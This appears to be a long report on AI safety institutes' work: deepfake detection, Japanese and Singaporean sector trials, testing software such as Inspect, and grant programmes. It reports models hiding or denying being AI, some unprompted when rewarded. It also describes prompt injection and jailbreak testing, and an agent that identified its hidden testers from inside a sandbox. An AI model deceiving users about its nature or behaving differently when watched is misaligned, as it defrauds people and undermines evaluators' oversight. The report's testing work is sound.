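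The result for the one-line instruction matters most for fraud. Companies that build products on a model can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. Anthropic's Claude Opus admitted being an AI nearly 90% of the time without the one-line instruction and less than 5% of the time with it. A scammer can add that line in seconds, so asking "Are you an AI?" is a reasonable check on an ordinary customer service line but almost useless against a scammer.

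A separate benchmark, Wynne's *Is This a Bot?*, had similar results. It tested eight leading language models and found that all of them concealed being AI when the operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without any such instruction if the task rewarded it. The second finding is more troubling for developers, because a model could deceive an honest company's customers without anyone at the company asking it to.

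Developers could train models to admit they are AI regardless of the system prompt, but this would interfere with role-play that users have chosen. It also wouldn't stop a criminal with an open-weight model, who could remove this behaviour with further training.

### How detection tools work and fail

If neither the listener nor the AI can be relied on to reveal a fake, the remaining option is software that examines the recording or image itself. To train such a tool for voices, developers collect many recordings and label each genuine or fake. They convert each recording into numbers, often a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, turns these numbers into a score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainly fake.

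At first the scores are useless. Training corrects them by measuring the error on each recording, commonly with this formula, where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine recording:

L = −[y × log(s) + (1 − y) × log(1 − s)]

The error is about 0.1 if a fake receives a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it receives 0.1, so confident mistakes count for much more. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error. The developers then set a threshold above which the tool raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

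The network learns whatever best separates the fakes from the genuine recordings in its training data. Often this is a trace of the particular generators that made the fakes, such as a faint buzz or an unnaturally smooth pitch. A new generator may leave different traces or hardly any, so its fakes get low scores and pass. The people running the tool may not notice for some time, because a missed fake raises no alarm. Phone lines also compress the sound and cut off high pitches, which can remove these traces. Fraudsters can also test a recording on a publicly available detector and alter it until it passes. Retraining on newer fakes helps, but someone has to collect them first.

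Even a tool that still works as intended can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that 1,000 of a million items are fake, and that a tool catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine items. It would flag 950 fakes and 19,980 genuine items, so only 4.5% of the flagged items would be fake.

In general, if p is the proportion of fakes, t the share of fakes the tool catches and f the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, the proportion of alarms that are right is:

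p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The table below changes one number at a time in this invented example.

| Situation, per million items | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 of 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| A new generator appears and the tool catches only 60% of fakes | 600 of 1,000 | 19,980 | 2.9% |
| The tool wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine items instead of 2% | 950 of 1,000 | 999 | 49% |
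| Someone has already picked out suspicious items, and 10% are fake | 95,000 of 100,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

The same tool can therefore help in a forensic laboratory, where an investigator already has a reason to doubt a recording, but be a nuisance on a phone network, where nearly every call is genuine. A claim that a detector is "95% accurate" is little use to a buyer without the false alarm rate and a realistic estimate of how common fakes are.

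### India's 13 projects

India's government has selected 13 projects on responsible AI over two rounds, including three on detecting deepfakes. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, funds them. Rajya Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a ministerial answer to India's upper house, lists the first eight projects, and the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the other five.

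| Round | Subject | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Making models forget selected training data | IIT Jodhpur |
| 2024 | Artificial data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| 2024 | Reducing bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| 2024 | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune; Mindgraph Technology (company) |
| 2024 | Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad; Telecommunication Engineering Center |
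| 2024 | Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| 2024 | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| 2024 | Track-LLM, for testing the governance of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| 2025 | Saakshya, deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur; IIT Madras |
| 2025 | AI Vishleshak, detection of audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi; Directorate of Forensic Services, Himachal Pradesh |
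| 2025 | Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur |
| 2025 | Gender bias in farming chatbots | Digital Futures Lab; Karya |
| 2025 | Anvil, security testing of generative AI | Globals ITES (company); IIIT Dharwad |

Most of the organisations doing this work are public universities and technical institutes. Globals ITES is the only company listed first on a project, and Mindgraph is a partner on another. Neither is working on deepfakes, so this is mainly a research programme with a small role for private industry.

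The projects are only loosely connected to the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Both belong to the same Mission, but counting the projects as the institute's own work would give it too much credit. When the minister listed the first eight projects in December 2024, the institute did not yet exist, and the government was still consulting on what it should look like. The second call for proposals had opened ten days earlier. It drew more than 400 proposals, which a committee of outside and official experts helped to evaluate. The ministry did not mention the institute when it announced the winners in October 2025.

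The three deepfake projects address different versions of the detection problem. Saakshya combines several AI agents with retrieval, meaning it looks up relevant material before reaching a judgement. This could help it explain a result or account for newer kinds of fake, if someone keeps the material up to date.

AI Vishleshak's developers want it to overcome three known weaknesses by resisting deliberate attempts to fool it, explaining its results, and working on content unlike its training data. The partnership with a state forensic service is sensible because forensic staff mostly examine items that someone already suspects, and a court will want reasons for the results.

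IIT Kharagpur's voice detector has the hardest task, because to stop a scam it has to classify a call in progress from a few seconds of poor-quality sound. If it screened all calls, most of its alarms could be false even with a low error rate. It would work better on unusual calls, such as those asking someone to move a large sum to a new account.

Neither of the Indian government's announcements includes a finished tool, an error rate or a list of users, and there is no good evidence so far that any of the 13 projects has delivered something a company or police force can use. It may be too soon to expect this of the five projects from October 2025, but the first eight have had almost two years.

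It is unclear whether the Korean and Singaporean institutes build detection tools themselves. The research organisations that host them could build such tools, but these would not necessarily be the safety institutes' projects.

### What a company can do with the results

The Thorn protocol is free and doesn't depend on a research result, so a company can start using it at once. A small platform that hosts image models and has no child safety team gets a list of measures, and a larger developer can compare the list with what it already does. But nobody checks whether companies follow the protocol, so a company can adopt the easy parts, skip the expensive ones and still claim to follow it.

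The ElevenLabs partnership offers knowledge, which takes longer to produce but may be more valuable. If UK AISI found that most people can't recognise an AI voice in conversation, ElevenLabs could add a spoken notice to its calls, and banks could stop relying on staff to recognise customers by ear. ElevenLabs may learn the results early, but other companies will have to wait for publication. RealityTest is already more useful to those companies because UK AISI has released the queries and the benchmark. Any developer can run it on a new model before release to see whether a single sentence makes the model hide that it is an AI.

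A working detection tool would be the easiest of these for a bank or phone company to understand, since the company could install it and act on its alarms. But the buyer would need to measure the tool's errors on its own calls, employ people to check what it flags, and get new versions as generators change. The Indian announcements cover who will build the tools but include no plan for who will maintain them. If funding ends when a university delivers its software, the detector will start to go out of date just as companies begin using it.

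## Trials with companies in particular sectors

J-AISI has organised much of its work around companies that build products, such as health apps, on someone else's language model. These companies cannot retrain the model or inspect its weights, but they choose its instructions, the documents it can search, the filters around it and the intended users. These choices can make the same model reasonably safe in one product and dangerous in another. Singapore has a similar programme, run by a public body other than its designated institute.

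### Why Japan works with companies that use AI

J-AISI runs these trials mainly for economic reasons. Japan is short of workers, and its government wants companies to adopt AI faster. J-AISI's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025) says that many organisations hesitate to adopt AI because they have no clear benchmark for how much safety work is enough. It argues for reducing risks to a level that society accepts, since eliminating them entirely isn't realistic. Testing the most advanced models for hacking ability would not help a hospital decide whether its note-taking software had reached that level.

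Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, compared national approaches in a May 2026 presentation, *AISIの活動紹介* ("Introduction to AISI's activities"). She said Britain and the United States build the ability to evaluate models inside government, while the EU relies on law and market rules. Japan wants companies, researchers and officials to create benchmarks together, which the government can then use in its own evaluations. This approach also suits a small institute that cannot demand access to foreign models.

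J-AISI also works with AI developers, and on 29 May 2026 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI, announced in *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). The memorandum covers safety evaluation, benchmarks, cybersecurity and the safety needs of particular industries, but the institute's summary describes an exchange of views and does not mention early access to models. In December 2025 Japan's prime minister had told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain, far more than J-AISI would have after its planned doubling. J-AISI said in a paper for the Cabinet Office that its work so far had been like making a ruler, and that it now needed to start measuring.

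### The Business Demonstration Working Group

J-AISI set up its Business Demonstration Working Group in March 2025. Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank, runs the secretariat, and about a dozen ministries and agencies observe. Two of the group's four parts deal with particular sectors, and the other two with problems that all sectors share.

| Group | Leader | Some of the other members | Main product of the first year |
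|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Ubie, a health technology start-up | Awarefy, MICIN, CMIC Holdings, Ajinomoto, SherLOCK | Guide to evaluating health products |
| Robotics | AIST, a public research institute | Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Panasonic, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric | Guide to evaluating robots that use AI |
| Data quality | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Not listed | Revised guidebook and a checklist |
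| Conformity assessment | J-AISI | Not listed | Report on the open issues |

The sector groups follow the same steps, according to J-AISI's summary of their first year. Members choose a commercially important use of AI and list what could go wrong. They turn those risks into test scenarios, define a good result and prepare the data. Then they run a trial, with the institute's free evaluation software or in a simulated setting, and write up what they learned as a guide for other companies.

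The data quality group examined how the quality of source data affects an AI system's answers, using the electronic edition of Japan's official gazette as one of its cases. The conformity assessment group is working out how to check an AI system against stated requirements, which might eventually lead to certificates or formal standards. It has made less progress than the other groups and spent its first year mainly defining the questions.

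### Three healthcare trials

The healthcare group met about once a month from April 2025 and reported its results the following March. Its activity report, *ヘルスケアSWG活動報告* (Inoue and Kazama, 2026), describes three trials. All three used ten headings from J-AISI's general evaluation guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024), which the institute updated in July 2026 to cover AI agents. The headings are harmful output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability.

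Ubie led a trial of software that drafts discharge summaries, the documents hospitals write when a patient goes home. The team used 40 sample summaries written by doctors. A second language model marked most of the drafts against written criteria, an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge. To check for misinformation, for example, the judge looked for:

- tests, findings or drugs that did not appear in the patient's record
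- wrong numbers or units, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose
- events in the wrong order
- causes and effects that contradicted the record
- unjustified steering towards alternative treatments

Some drafts left out symptoms, invented facts or contained statements with no clear source. Some prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, also made the software produce irrelevant material. The quality of the drafts changed little when the team added typing errors and variant spellings, and scores did not differ much between groups of patients or hospital departments. Changes to the prompts and the surrounding software reduced the faults.

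The trial used only 40 summaries, so a fault that affects 7% of summaries had about a one in 20 chance of never appearing. Differences between patient groups are even harder to detect, because each group contains only some of the 40. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the faults it found are real, but weak evidence that there are no others. The scores also changed with the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions.

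Awarefy tested its own mental health app, in which people discuss their problems with a chatbot. Psychologists took patterns from real use of the app and wrote example messages, with criteria for a good reply. An AI model expanded these into 280 variations. The judge gave each of the chatbot's replies a 1 or a 0. After the first round, Awarefy revised its prompts and some of the criteria, then repeated the test.

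| Heading | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 61.2 | 68.7 |
| Misinformation | 74.4 | 66.7 |
| Fairness | 95.4 | 80 |
| High-risk or unintended use | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| Privacy | 90 | 70 |
| Robustness | 56.4 | 65.4 |

Four of the six scores fell. Awarefy's explanation is that it had made some criteria stricter, which is plausible, but because the prompts changed as well, the table cannot show whether the chatbot got better or worse. The company warned that the scores have little meaning in themselves and that no particular number counts as a pass. It valued the trial mostly because it gave staff a regular way to discuss and correct the product's behaviour. (Awarefy assessed the other four headings with qualitative questions, and those scores did not change.)

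Two of the published examples also raise doubts about the marking. In one, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot replied with sympathy but did not mention professional help. It scored 0, although the criteria described a referral only as desirable. In the other, a user wanted to recover from panic disorder without going to hospital. The chatbot again replied with sympathy but no referral, and scored 1, although the criteria required it to encourage the user to consult a professional about treatment. Two examples out of 280 prove little, but someone relying on the scores would want a psychologist to re-mark a sample. Because of a software limit, the test also covered only one message and one reply, and a conversation about suicide can go wrong over many messages.

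The third trial examined a model with no product built around it. SherLOCK, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried to make a Japanese medical language model give dangerous answers. A judge model graded the replies first, and people made the final decision. The medical model sometimes gave confident advice on emergencies and medicines without explaining when the advice applied or how uncertain it was. It also made general claims about the health of particular ethnic groups without showing that the evidence was representative. Slightly rewording a request or rewriting it as a dialogue changed the model's safety score by up to 18.6 points.

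SherLOCK concluded that controls inside the model are not enough, and that a medical product also needs input and output filters and repeated testing by outsiders. SherLOCK does such testing itself, so it has an interest in the last recommendation. Still, the unstable scores support that recommendation, because a single test with one set of wordings could give a misleadingly good result.

### The healthcare guide

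The group's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* came out in early April 2026. It is for companies that build text-based health products on existing models, such as tools for drafting medical records, health advice chatbots and medication reminders. It excludes image and voice systems and software that legally counts as a medical device, which already needs approval under Japan's pharmaceutical law.

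That last boundary is hard to maintain. People may ask a wellness chatbot for a diagnosis regardless of its terms of use, so that an unapproved product ends up being used as a medical device. The guide treats this as one of the main risks to plan for. A health chatbot can also do damage without diagnosing anyone. The group cites a 2023 case in which an American charity for people with eating disorders had to withdraw its chatbot, Tessa, after it recommended calorie restriction and ways to lose weight.

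The guide applies the ten headings to five phases of a product's life: design, choice of model, building, testing, and operation after launch. For misinformation, a company would first decide which errors it could never accept, such as a wrong dose. It would then compare models on medical benchmarks, connect the chosen model to reliable documents, measure how often the finished product generates made-up facts, and keep measuring after launch. Each phase ends with a checklist. One item is whether the company has made it impossible to release the product without a safety review.

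Throughout, the guide recommends evaluating the whole product, including its database, screens and disclaimers. This is its most useful idea, and the trials support it, since changes outside the model fixed some of the faults in the discharge summaries. The guide also advises small companies without a doctor or lawyer to hire outside advisers for those roles.

The checklists are generic, so each company has to decide which items matter for its product. *ヘルスケア領域における AI セーフティ評価観点ガイド 付録* (2026), an appendix to the guide, suggests loading the main chapters into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and asking for a version adapted to the company's case. This is convenient for firms with few specialists, but they are also the least able to notice if the AI leaves out something important.

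The group planned to spend fiscal 2026, which began in April, testing whether the guide works. Companies would use it to develop or check real products, and the group would run a trial evaluation of a product that several hospitals use. The group may later extend the guide to medical devices and AI agents.

### Robots in a café and on a pavement

Safety rules for robots already cover collisions, electric shocks and emergency stops, but adding a language model creates risks that these rules do not cover. J-AISI's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field* gives the examples of a robot that recommends alcohol to a child and one that readily agrees when a customer asks for 100 cups of coffee. The paper sorts the dangers into physical, psychological (a robot that frightens people) and social (one that discriminates or spreads false information).

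It ran two trials with real machines. Yoshihiro Nakabo, the AIST robotics researcher who leads the group, reported the results in *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (2026).

In the café trial at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries site, a robot took an order, collected the drink and delivered it to a meeting room. The team staged normal deliveries and awkward exceptions. Evaluators watched and used an assessment sheet to note every risk they saw. They then compared these notes with the list of headings the group had prepared in advance.

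The checklist proved weak in three areas. It didn't adequately cover exceptions in daily operation, such as a robot that interrupts the wrong meeting or gets stuck because nobody opens a door. It dealt poorly with changes to the building, which can make the robot's map wrong and cause a collision. It also gave too little weight to people's reactions, including irritation, distrust and falls by people the robot had startled. These findings are helpful because a test designed at a desk would have missed the problems. Nakabo gave no failure rate for the robot, so the trial does not show how safe it is.

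The group also tried using ChatGPT to draft parts of the risk assessment, which cut about half a day's work to a few minutes. People prepared the material beforehand and checked the result afterwards.

The other trial involved small delivery vehicles. Since 2023, Japanese law has let these vehicles use pavements under remote operation, and they may drive themselves as long as a person can take over at any time. So far, one person has supervised up to four at a time. The trial partly examined whether that person gets the right warnings early enough to decide whether to step in, and whether anyone can explain afterwards why a vehicle acted as it did. Nakabo's premise is that a person, unlike an AI system, can take responsibility for an accident.

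AIST's robot and Panasonic's robot drove a route near a railway station in Tokyo, through two buildings and a partly covered area that the team treated as a public road. The planned obstacles included traffic cones, a person standing in the way, a group of people with a narrow gap between them, someone walking slowly ahead and a blind corner. AIST's robot steered around the cones by itself. Panasonic's stopped and alerted its operator, who steered it around them remotely. The team saw no notable difference between the two and nothing that seemed unnatural.

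Cones are the easiest of these obstacles because they don't move. Nakabo did not report how the robots and operators handled the group with the narrow gap, where it is unclear whether the robot should go through at all. That result would matter most for a busy pavement. An earlier plan for the trial was for people to supervise ten robots with AI support, which would test an operator's attention much more than supervising two.

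J-AISI (2026) published the robotics guide on 23 July. For the rest of the year the group planned longer runs on public roads, more work on service robots and possibly a trial with industrial robots that work beside people.

### JAI-Trust

JAI-Trust, a project that J-AISI presented on 21 May 2026, is meant to produce shared benchmarks, data and tools that give companies comparable scores, which the sector groups' guides do not. It started outside the institute, after researchers and developers agreed at a symposium in summer 2025 that Japan needed safety benchmarks made by a community. About 60 people attended the first meeting that autumn. The language model centre at Japan's National Institute of Informatics paid for most of the first year, and the project moved under J-AISI's name in fiscal 2026.

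Participants are mostly unpaid, and the budget goes on computing, data and tools. By 18 May, 122 people had joined the online workspace for active members. They work in ten subgroups:

- bias
- risks from conversations with AI
- false information
- particular fields, beginning with agriculture
- jailbreaks
- leaks of information
- security and AI agents
- systems that combine text with images or other media
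- robotics
- a platform for running the tests

Satoshi Sekine, who leads the project, argues in *JAI-Trust* (2026) that developers cannot be trusted to write the tests for their own models, because they will find it difficult or be tempted to cheat. He also argues that no single organisation should define safety for everyone, since a definition works only if the public eventually accepts it.

A community dilutes the influence of any one company, but companies with products to sell still help to write the tests, because people from SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models, and the telecoms company NTT hold leading positions. Publishing the test questions, with the reasons for including them, would let outsiders check for favouritism, although developers could then train their models on them. The May event presented half a year of work and recruited more volunteers. Murakami wants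 J-AISI to base its own evaluations on the benchmarks, so their quality will matter beyond the project.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital industry, runs the country's best-known trials with companies jointly with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it set up. The Digital Trust Centre, Singapore's designated institute, does not run them. The agency and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, which paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies.

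The pairs tested whole applications, as the Japanese groups mostly did, and the organisers drew four lessons in a report that May:

- Decide which risks matter in the particular setting before designing any tests.
- Expect to create test data, because suitable data rarely exists already.
- Examine the intermediate steps inside an application as well as its final answer.
- Use language models as judges, but design their instructions carefully and check their marks against human ones.

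The Japanese trials had the same problems with data and judges. The two programmes worked in different countries with different companies, so the fact that they broadly agree on what makes these tests hard is stronger evidence than either provides alone.

The Japanese and Singaporean trials differ mainly in who does the testing. Awarefy evaluated its own chatbot, and of the three Japanese healthcare trials, only SherLOCK's was designed to be run by an outsider. In Singapore, every organisation worked with an outside specialist. An outsider has less reason to be lenient and brings experience from other clients, though a tester that hopes for repeat business may not want to embarrass the company it is testing. Singapore also wants to build a market for such testers, whereas Japan has put more effort into guides that companies can follow on their own.

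In July 2025 the same two bodies opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues the pairing as an ongoing programme. It also covers AI agents and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection.

### How far the results carry

Companies volunteered for all of these trials. Those that come forward probably care more about safety than average, have staff to spare and expect their product to do reasonably well. A careless company would be unlikely to let an institute publish its failures. The Japan Digital Health Alliance, the industry group that works with J-AISI on health care, has more than 100 member companies, while J-AISI's healthcare group lists seven participants. The trials can reveal kinds of fault that other companies should look for, but nobody can use them to estimate how common those faults are in Japanese health products.

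A trial of one application is also poor evidence about the model it uses. If Awarefy's chatbot scores badly for robustness, the cause could be the model, Awarefy's instructions to it, or the judge. Another company could use the same model with better instructions and get quite different results. Similarly, SherLOCK's attacks on a medical model by itself do not show how a hospital product with filters would respond to the same messages.

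Trial results can also become outdated, because a supplier can update its model without changing anything the customer sees, and the product may then behave differently from the one in the trial. The healthcare guide therefore recommends that companies keep monitoring after launch. This costs more than a one-off test, and no institute checks whether companies do it.

### AI inside government

An institute can also help governments choose which AI to use. US CAISI has signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, the work supports USAi, a platform opened in 2025 where agencies can try and compare generative AI tools.

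US CAISI agreed to supply ways of measuring security, reliability and performance on an agency's own tasks. It will also help to write guidelines for assessing a tool before an agency adopts it, and to develop software for measuring how well the tool works afterwards. Other planned material is meant to help officials buy AI. The announcement contained no test results. US CAISI has a small staff and no permanent director, so it is uncertain how much of this it can deliver.

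The arrangement could still give US CAISI some indirect influence over developers, because an agency can refuse to buy a model that does badly in a test. That would work only if agencies used the results when buying AI, which the announcement does not require.

Officials also want to know whether AI saves staff time, which is a separate question from whether it is safe. UK AISI examined AI and worker productivity in a pilot study in 2026.

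## Free evaluation software and research grants

A small institute cannot test every product or study every risk itself, but free software and research grants get outsiders to do part of the work. Once the institute builds a testing tool, companies, universities and other governments can run their own tests with it. A grant pays for a particular project that the institute wants done but lacks the staff or expertise to do.

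### How a test in Inspect works

Inspect is UK AISI's free framework for testing language models. The institute made it open source in May 2024, so anyone can read, use and change the code. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, many of the institute's own tests of leading models run on Inspect.

A test in Inspect is called a task and has three parts. The dataset is a list of questions or assignments, usually with the correct answers. The solver is the procedure the model uses to attempt each one, and the scorer marks the result. VIPS's teaching page *Inspect AI* gives a short example in Python code.

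Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can name capital cities. One entry in the dataset pairs the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the correct answer, "Canberra". The tester picks the simplest solver, which sends the question to the model and collects the reply, and a simple scorer, which by default checks whether the reply ends with the correct answer. Inspect repeats this for every question, calculates the average score and saves a log that the tester can read.

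A model that replies "The capital is Canberra" gets the mark, but one that replies "Canberra, not Sydney" gets nothing, although it is also right. The tester could tell the scorer to accept the correct answer anywhere in the reply, but then "Sydney, not Canberra" would pass too. A second language model could mark the replies instead, though it would also make mistakes. Even a quiz this simple can give a misleading score, so testers need to read some of the replies.

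The same three parts work for much harder tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the solver lets the model issue commands over many rounds, and the scorer checks whether the model found the hidden text. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the software includes ready-made components for using tools, holding long conversations and having another model mark the answers, and other programmers can add their own.

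### Shared tests and sandboxes

In November 2024 UK AISI opened Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests written for Inspect, which it built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the collection started with dozens of tests in areas such as coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and safeguards. By May 2026 UK AISI counted more than 200. Volunteers write many of them, some in organised groups that work together for five weeks.

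The collection saves researchers from rewriting well-known tests, and two teams that run the same code can compare their scores more reliably. But a fault in a shared test gives every team the same wrong result. Institutes still need some private tests, because developers can train their models on public ones.

When a test lets a model run commands, testers usually protect other computers by running those commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to outside systems and data. If the model deletes every file, it destroys only a disposable copy. In August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a toolkit for running such tests. A companion package, Inspect Cyber, provides a standard way to set up hacking tests, because teams were often rewriting the same setup code for each new one, according to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*.

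A sandbox restricts an agent only as far as its settings do. In UK AISI's testing incident of July 2026, staff had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out. An agent can also learn about its surroundings from inside a sandbox. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This matters for secrecy and for the accuracy of tests, because a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

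### Tools released in 2026

The Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, covers the methods UK AISI has developed for testing advanced models at scale. The institute published parts of its own research software with it. New testing teams can use Inspect as their basic software, and the playbook is meant to share experience they would otherwise have to gain through their own mistakes.

Later that summer the institute released optstop, a tool that decides when a test has run long enough. It continues where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. A standard formula shows why this saves money. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts do not affect one another, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between the measured score and the true success rate) after n attempts is:

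SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

After 100 attempts each, the measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points for a model whose true rate is 50%, but only 1 point for a model whose true rate is 99%. The tester would need 2,500 attempts to measure the first model as precisely as the second. Giving both models the same number of attempts therefore wastes computing time on the second.

Stopping early can make a result look more certain than it is. If a model succeeds in all of its first ten attempts, putting the measured rate of 100% into the formula gives a standard error of zero, although ten attempts are weak evidence of its true success rate. A sensible stopping rule allows for this, for instance by requiring a minimum number of attempts.

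In October 2026 UK AISI added Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a long test, pick out the parts that need a closer look and check their interpretation against the original record. One attempt at a simulated attack can leave a record far too long for anyone to read, and the score alone can hide cheating.

### Who uses Inspect

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, but they don't name any. UK AISI's list of extensions includes a Transluce tool for summarising and searching records of what agents did, a Fulcrum Research platform for understanding and improving agents, and an Arcadia extension that connects Inspect to a commercial service for tracking experiments. These extensions are good evidence that Inspect has spread among independent researchers,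 because few organisations would write add-ons for software that nobody around them used.

There is less evidence that AI developers use Inspect. Another group, Meridian, wrote an extension that runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents inside Inspect. This suggests that outsiders want to test those products, but not that the two companies use Inspect themselves. Not every institute relies only on Inspect, either. The Korean institute used its own tools for its first published evaluation, and J-AISI wrote separate software for Japanese companies.

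Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect to become the standard tool for public bodies, testing companies and developers. They argue that this would make it cheaper to start a testing company, and that British firms would benefit from working close to its maintainers. The plan would need steady government funding. Anyone may keep a copy of open-source code if its sponsor loses interest, but someone still has to fix faults and adapt it to new models.

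### Japan's evaluation tool

In September 2025, J-AISI released its AI Safety Evaluation Environment, which is also free and open source. Inspect suits people who write their own tests in code, while the Japanese tool has a graphical interface. It is built around the ten headings of J-AISI's evaluation guide, so a company without specialist testers can start from an existing marking scheme.

AISI Japan's *事業実証WGの取組について* (2025), a presentation on the institute's working groups, shows how the tool works using a request for bomb-making instructions. The tool sends the request to the company's AI system. A second AI model then compares the reply with a reference answer, following written marking instructions. The tool produces scores and a summary under the ten headings, some of which require qualitative judgement instead of calculation.

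In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force to examine the tool and suggest improvements. Its members included NTT and two other NTT group companies, SB Intuitions, NEC, Fujitsu, Nomura Research Institute, Preferred Networks, Microsoft, Citadel AI and Ridge-i. No company led it, and Mitsubishi Research Institute ran the secretariat with J-AISI. Members tried the tool and listed its faults, and the task force interviewed four experts in business and law. About 100 people attended a public meeting in February 2026.

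AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), published on 15 April, describes some difficulties that have little to do with software. Companies found it hard to explain, even internally, why safety tests were necessary, because competing frameworks define AI safety differently. They had no clear threshold for a good enough result. They also struggled to show a financial return on the tests, so the people responsible for risk had trouble competing for money with those who wanted to use more AI. The task force concluded that AISI Japan should first provide comprehensive guidelines and treat the tool as one way to follow them.

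The members also wanted many changes to the tool itself:

- ready-made test data for more industries and uses, and help for companies that write their own
- data on Japanese concerns, such as public morality and risks for particular age groups
- tests of AI agents, robots and systems that handle more than text
- attacks that unfold over several messages
- marking by several AI models, whose results the tool would compare or combine
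- faster tests, warnings that put the most serious risks first, and a clearer display of why the judge gave a mark

Two of these requests address weaknesses that the healthcare trials exposed. Awarefy's test covered only single exchanges, and the scores in another trial changed with the choice of judge. Using several judges should reduce the second problem, but they could all make the same mistake if their training was similar.

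The task force has not yet promised any of these changes. It sorted the problems by urgency and by the level of safety they concern, and it plans to work with J-AISI on a roadmap. Detailed discussion of the tool's functions was due to begin in fiscal 2026.

Members and experts also hoped that companies could one day use the results to show that they had taken reasonable care. This would give companies a strong reason to run the tests, and it could help a careful company after an accident. It would also make errors in the tool more serious, because a company could defend a dangerous product with a good score from unreliable marking. A company could also choose test data on which its product was likely to do well. J-AISI would need to settle how to check the marking before courts or customers gave the scores much weight.

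### The British grant programmes

UK AISI has run three main grant programmes since 2024. India has similarly used public money to fund 13 responsible AI projects, though they are only loosely linked to the Indian institute.

| Programme | Opened | Total funding | Size of grants | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | At most £4m for the 20 awards | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 |
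| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | Over 100 in the first three months | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15m, later £27m | Usually £50,000 to £1m | Over 800 | 60 |

The systemic safety grants fund projects on risks that arise when hospitals, banks, transport systems and other institutions come to depend on AI. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the process, but UK AISI made the final selection, and fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded.

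The 20 winners, announced in April 2025, work on practical problems. A team at the company Newton's Tree is studying how to supervise language models in clinical care. Researchers at Ulster University are looking at AI agents in judicial decisions, and a group led from Southampton is measuring how well AI can work out where someone took a photograph. Others are writing AI risk training for trade union members and studying safety in high-hazard industries.

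UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) explained how to get funding in a second phase. As of late October 2026, UK AISI had not announced one on its blog.

The Challenge Fund supports research on urgent questions about AI security, such as misuse by criminals and attacks on safeguards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a budget of £5m. That would pay for 25 to 100 projects at the advertised grant sizes. UK AISI's *Grants* says that universities and non-profits from any country can apply, and that the institute's researchers help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.

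The fund originally paid researchers only after they finished a project, which was hard on small organisations. After applicants complained, the institute switched to monthly payments for work already done, according to UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Researchers still have to spend the money before they are reimbursed.

### The Alignment Project

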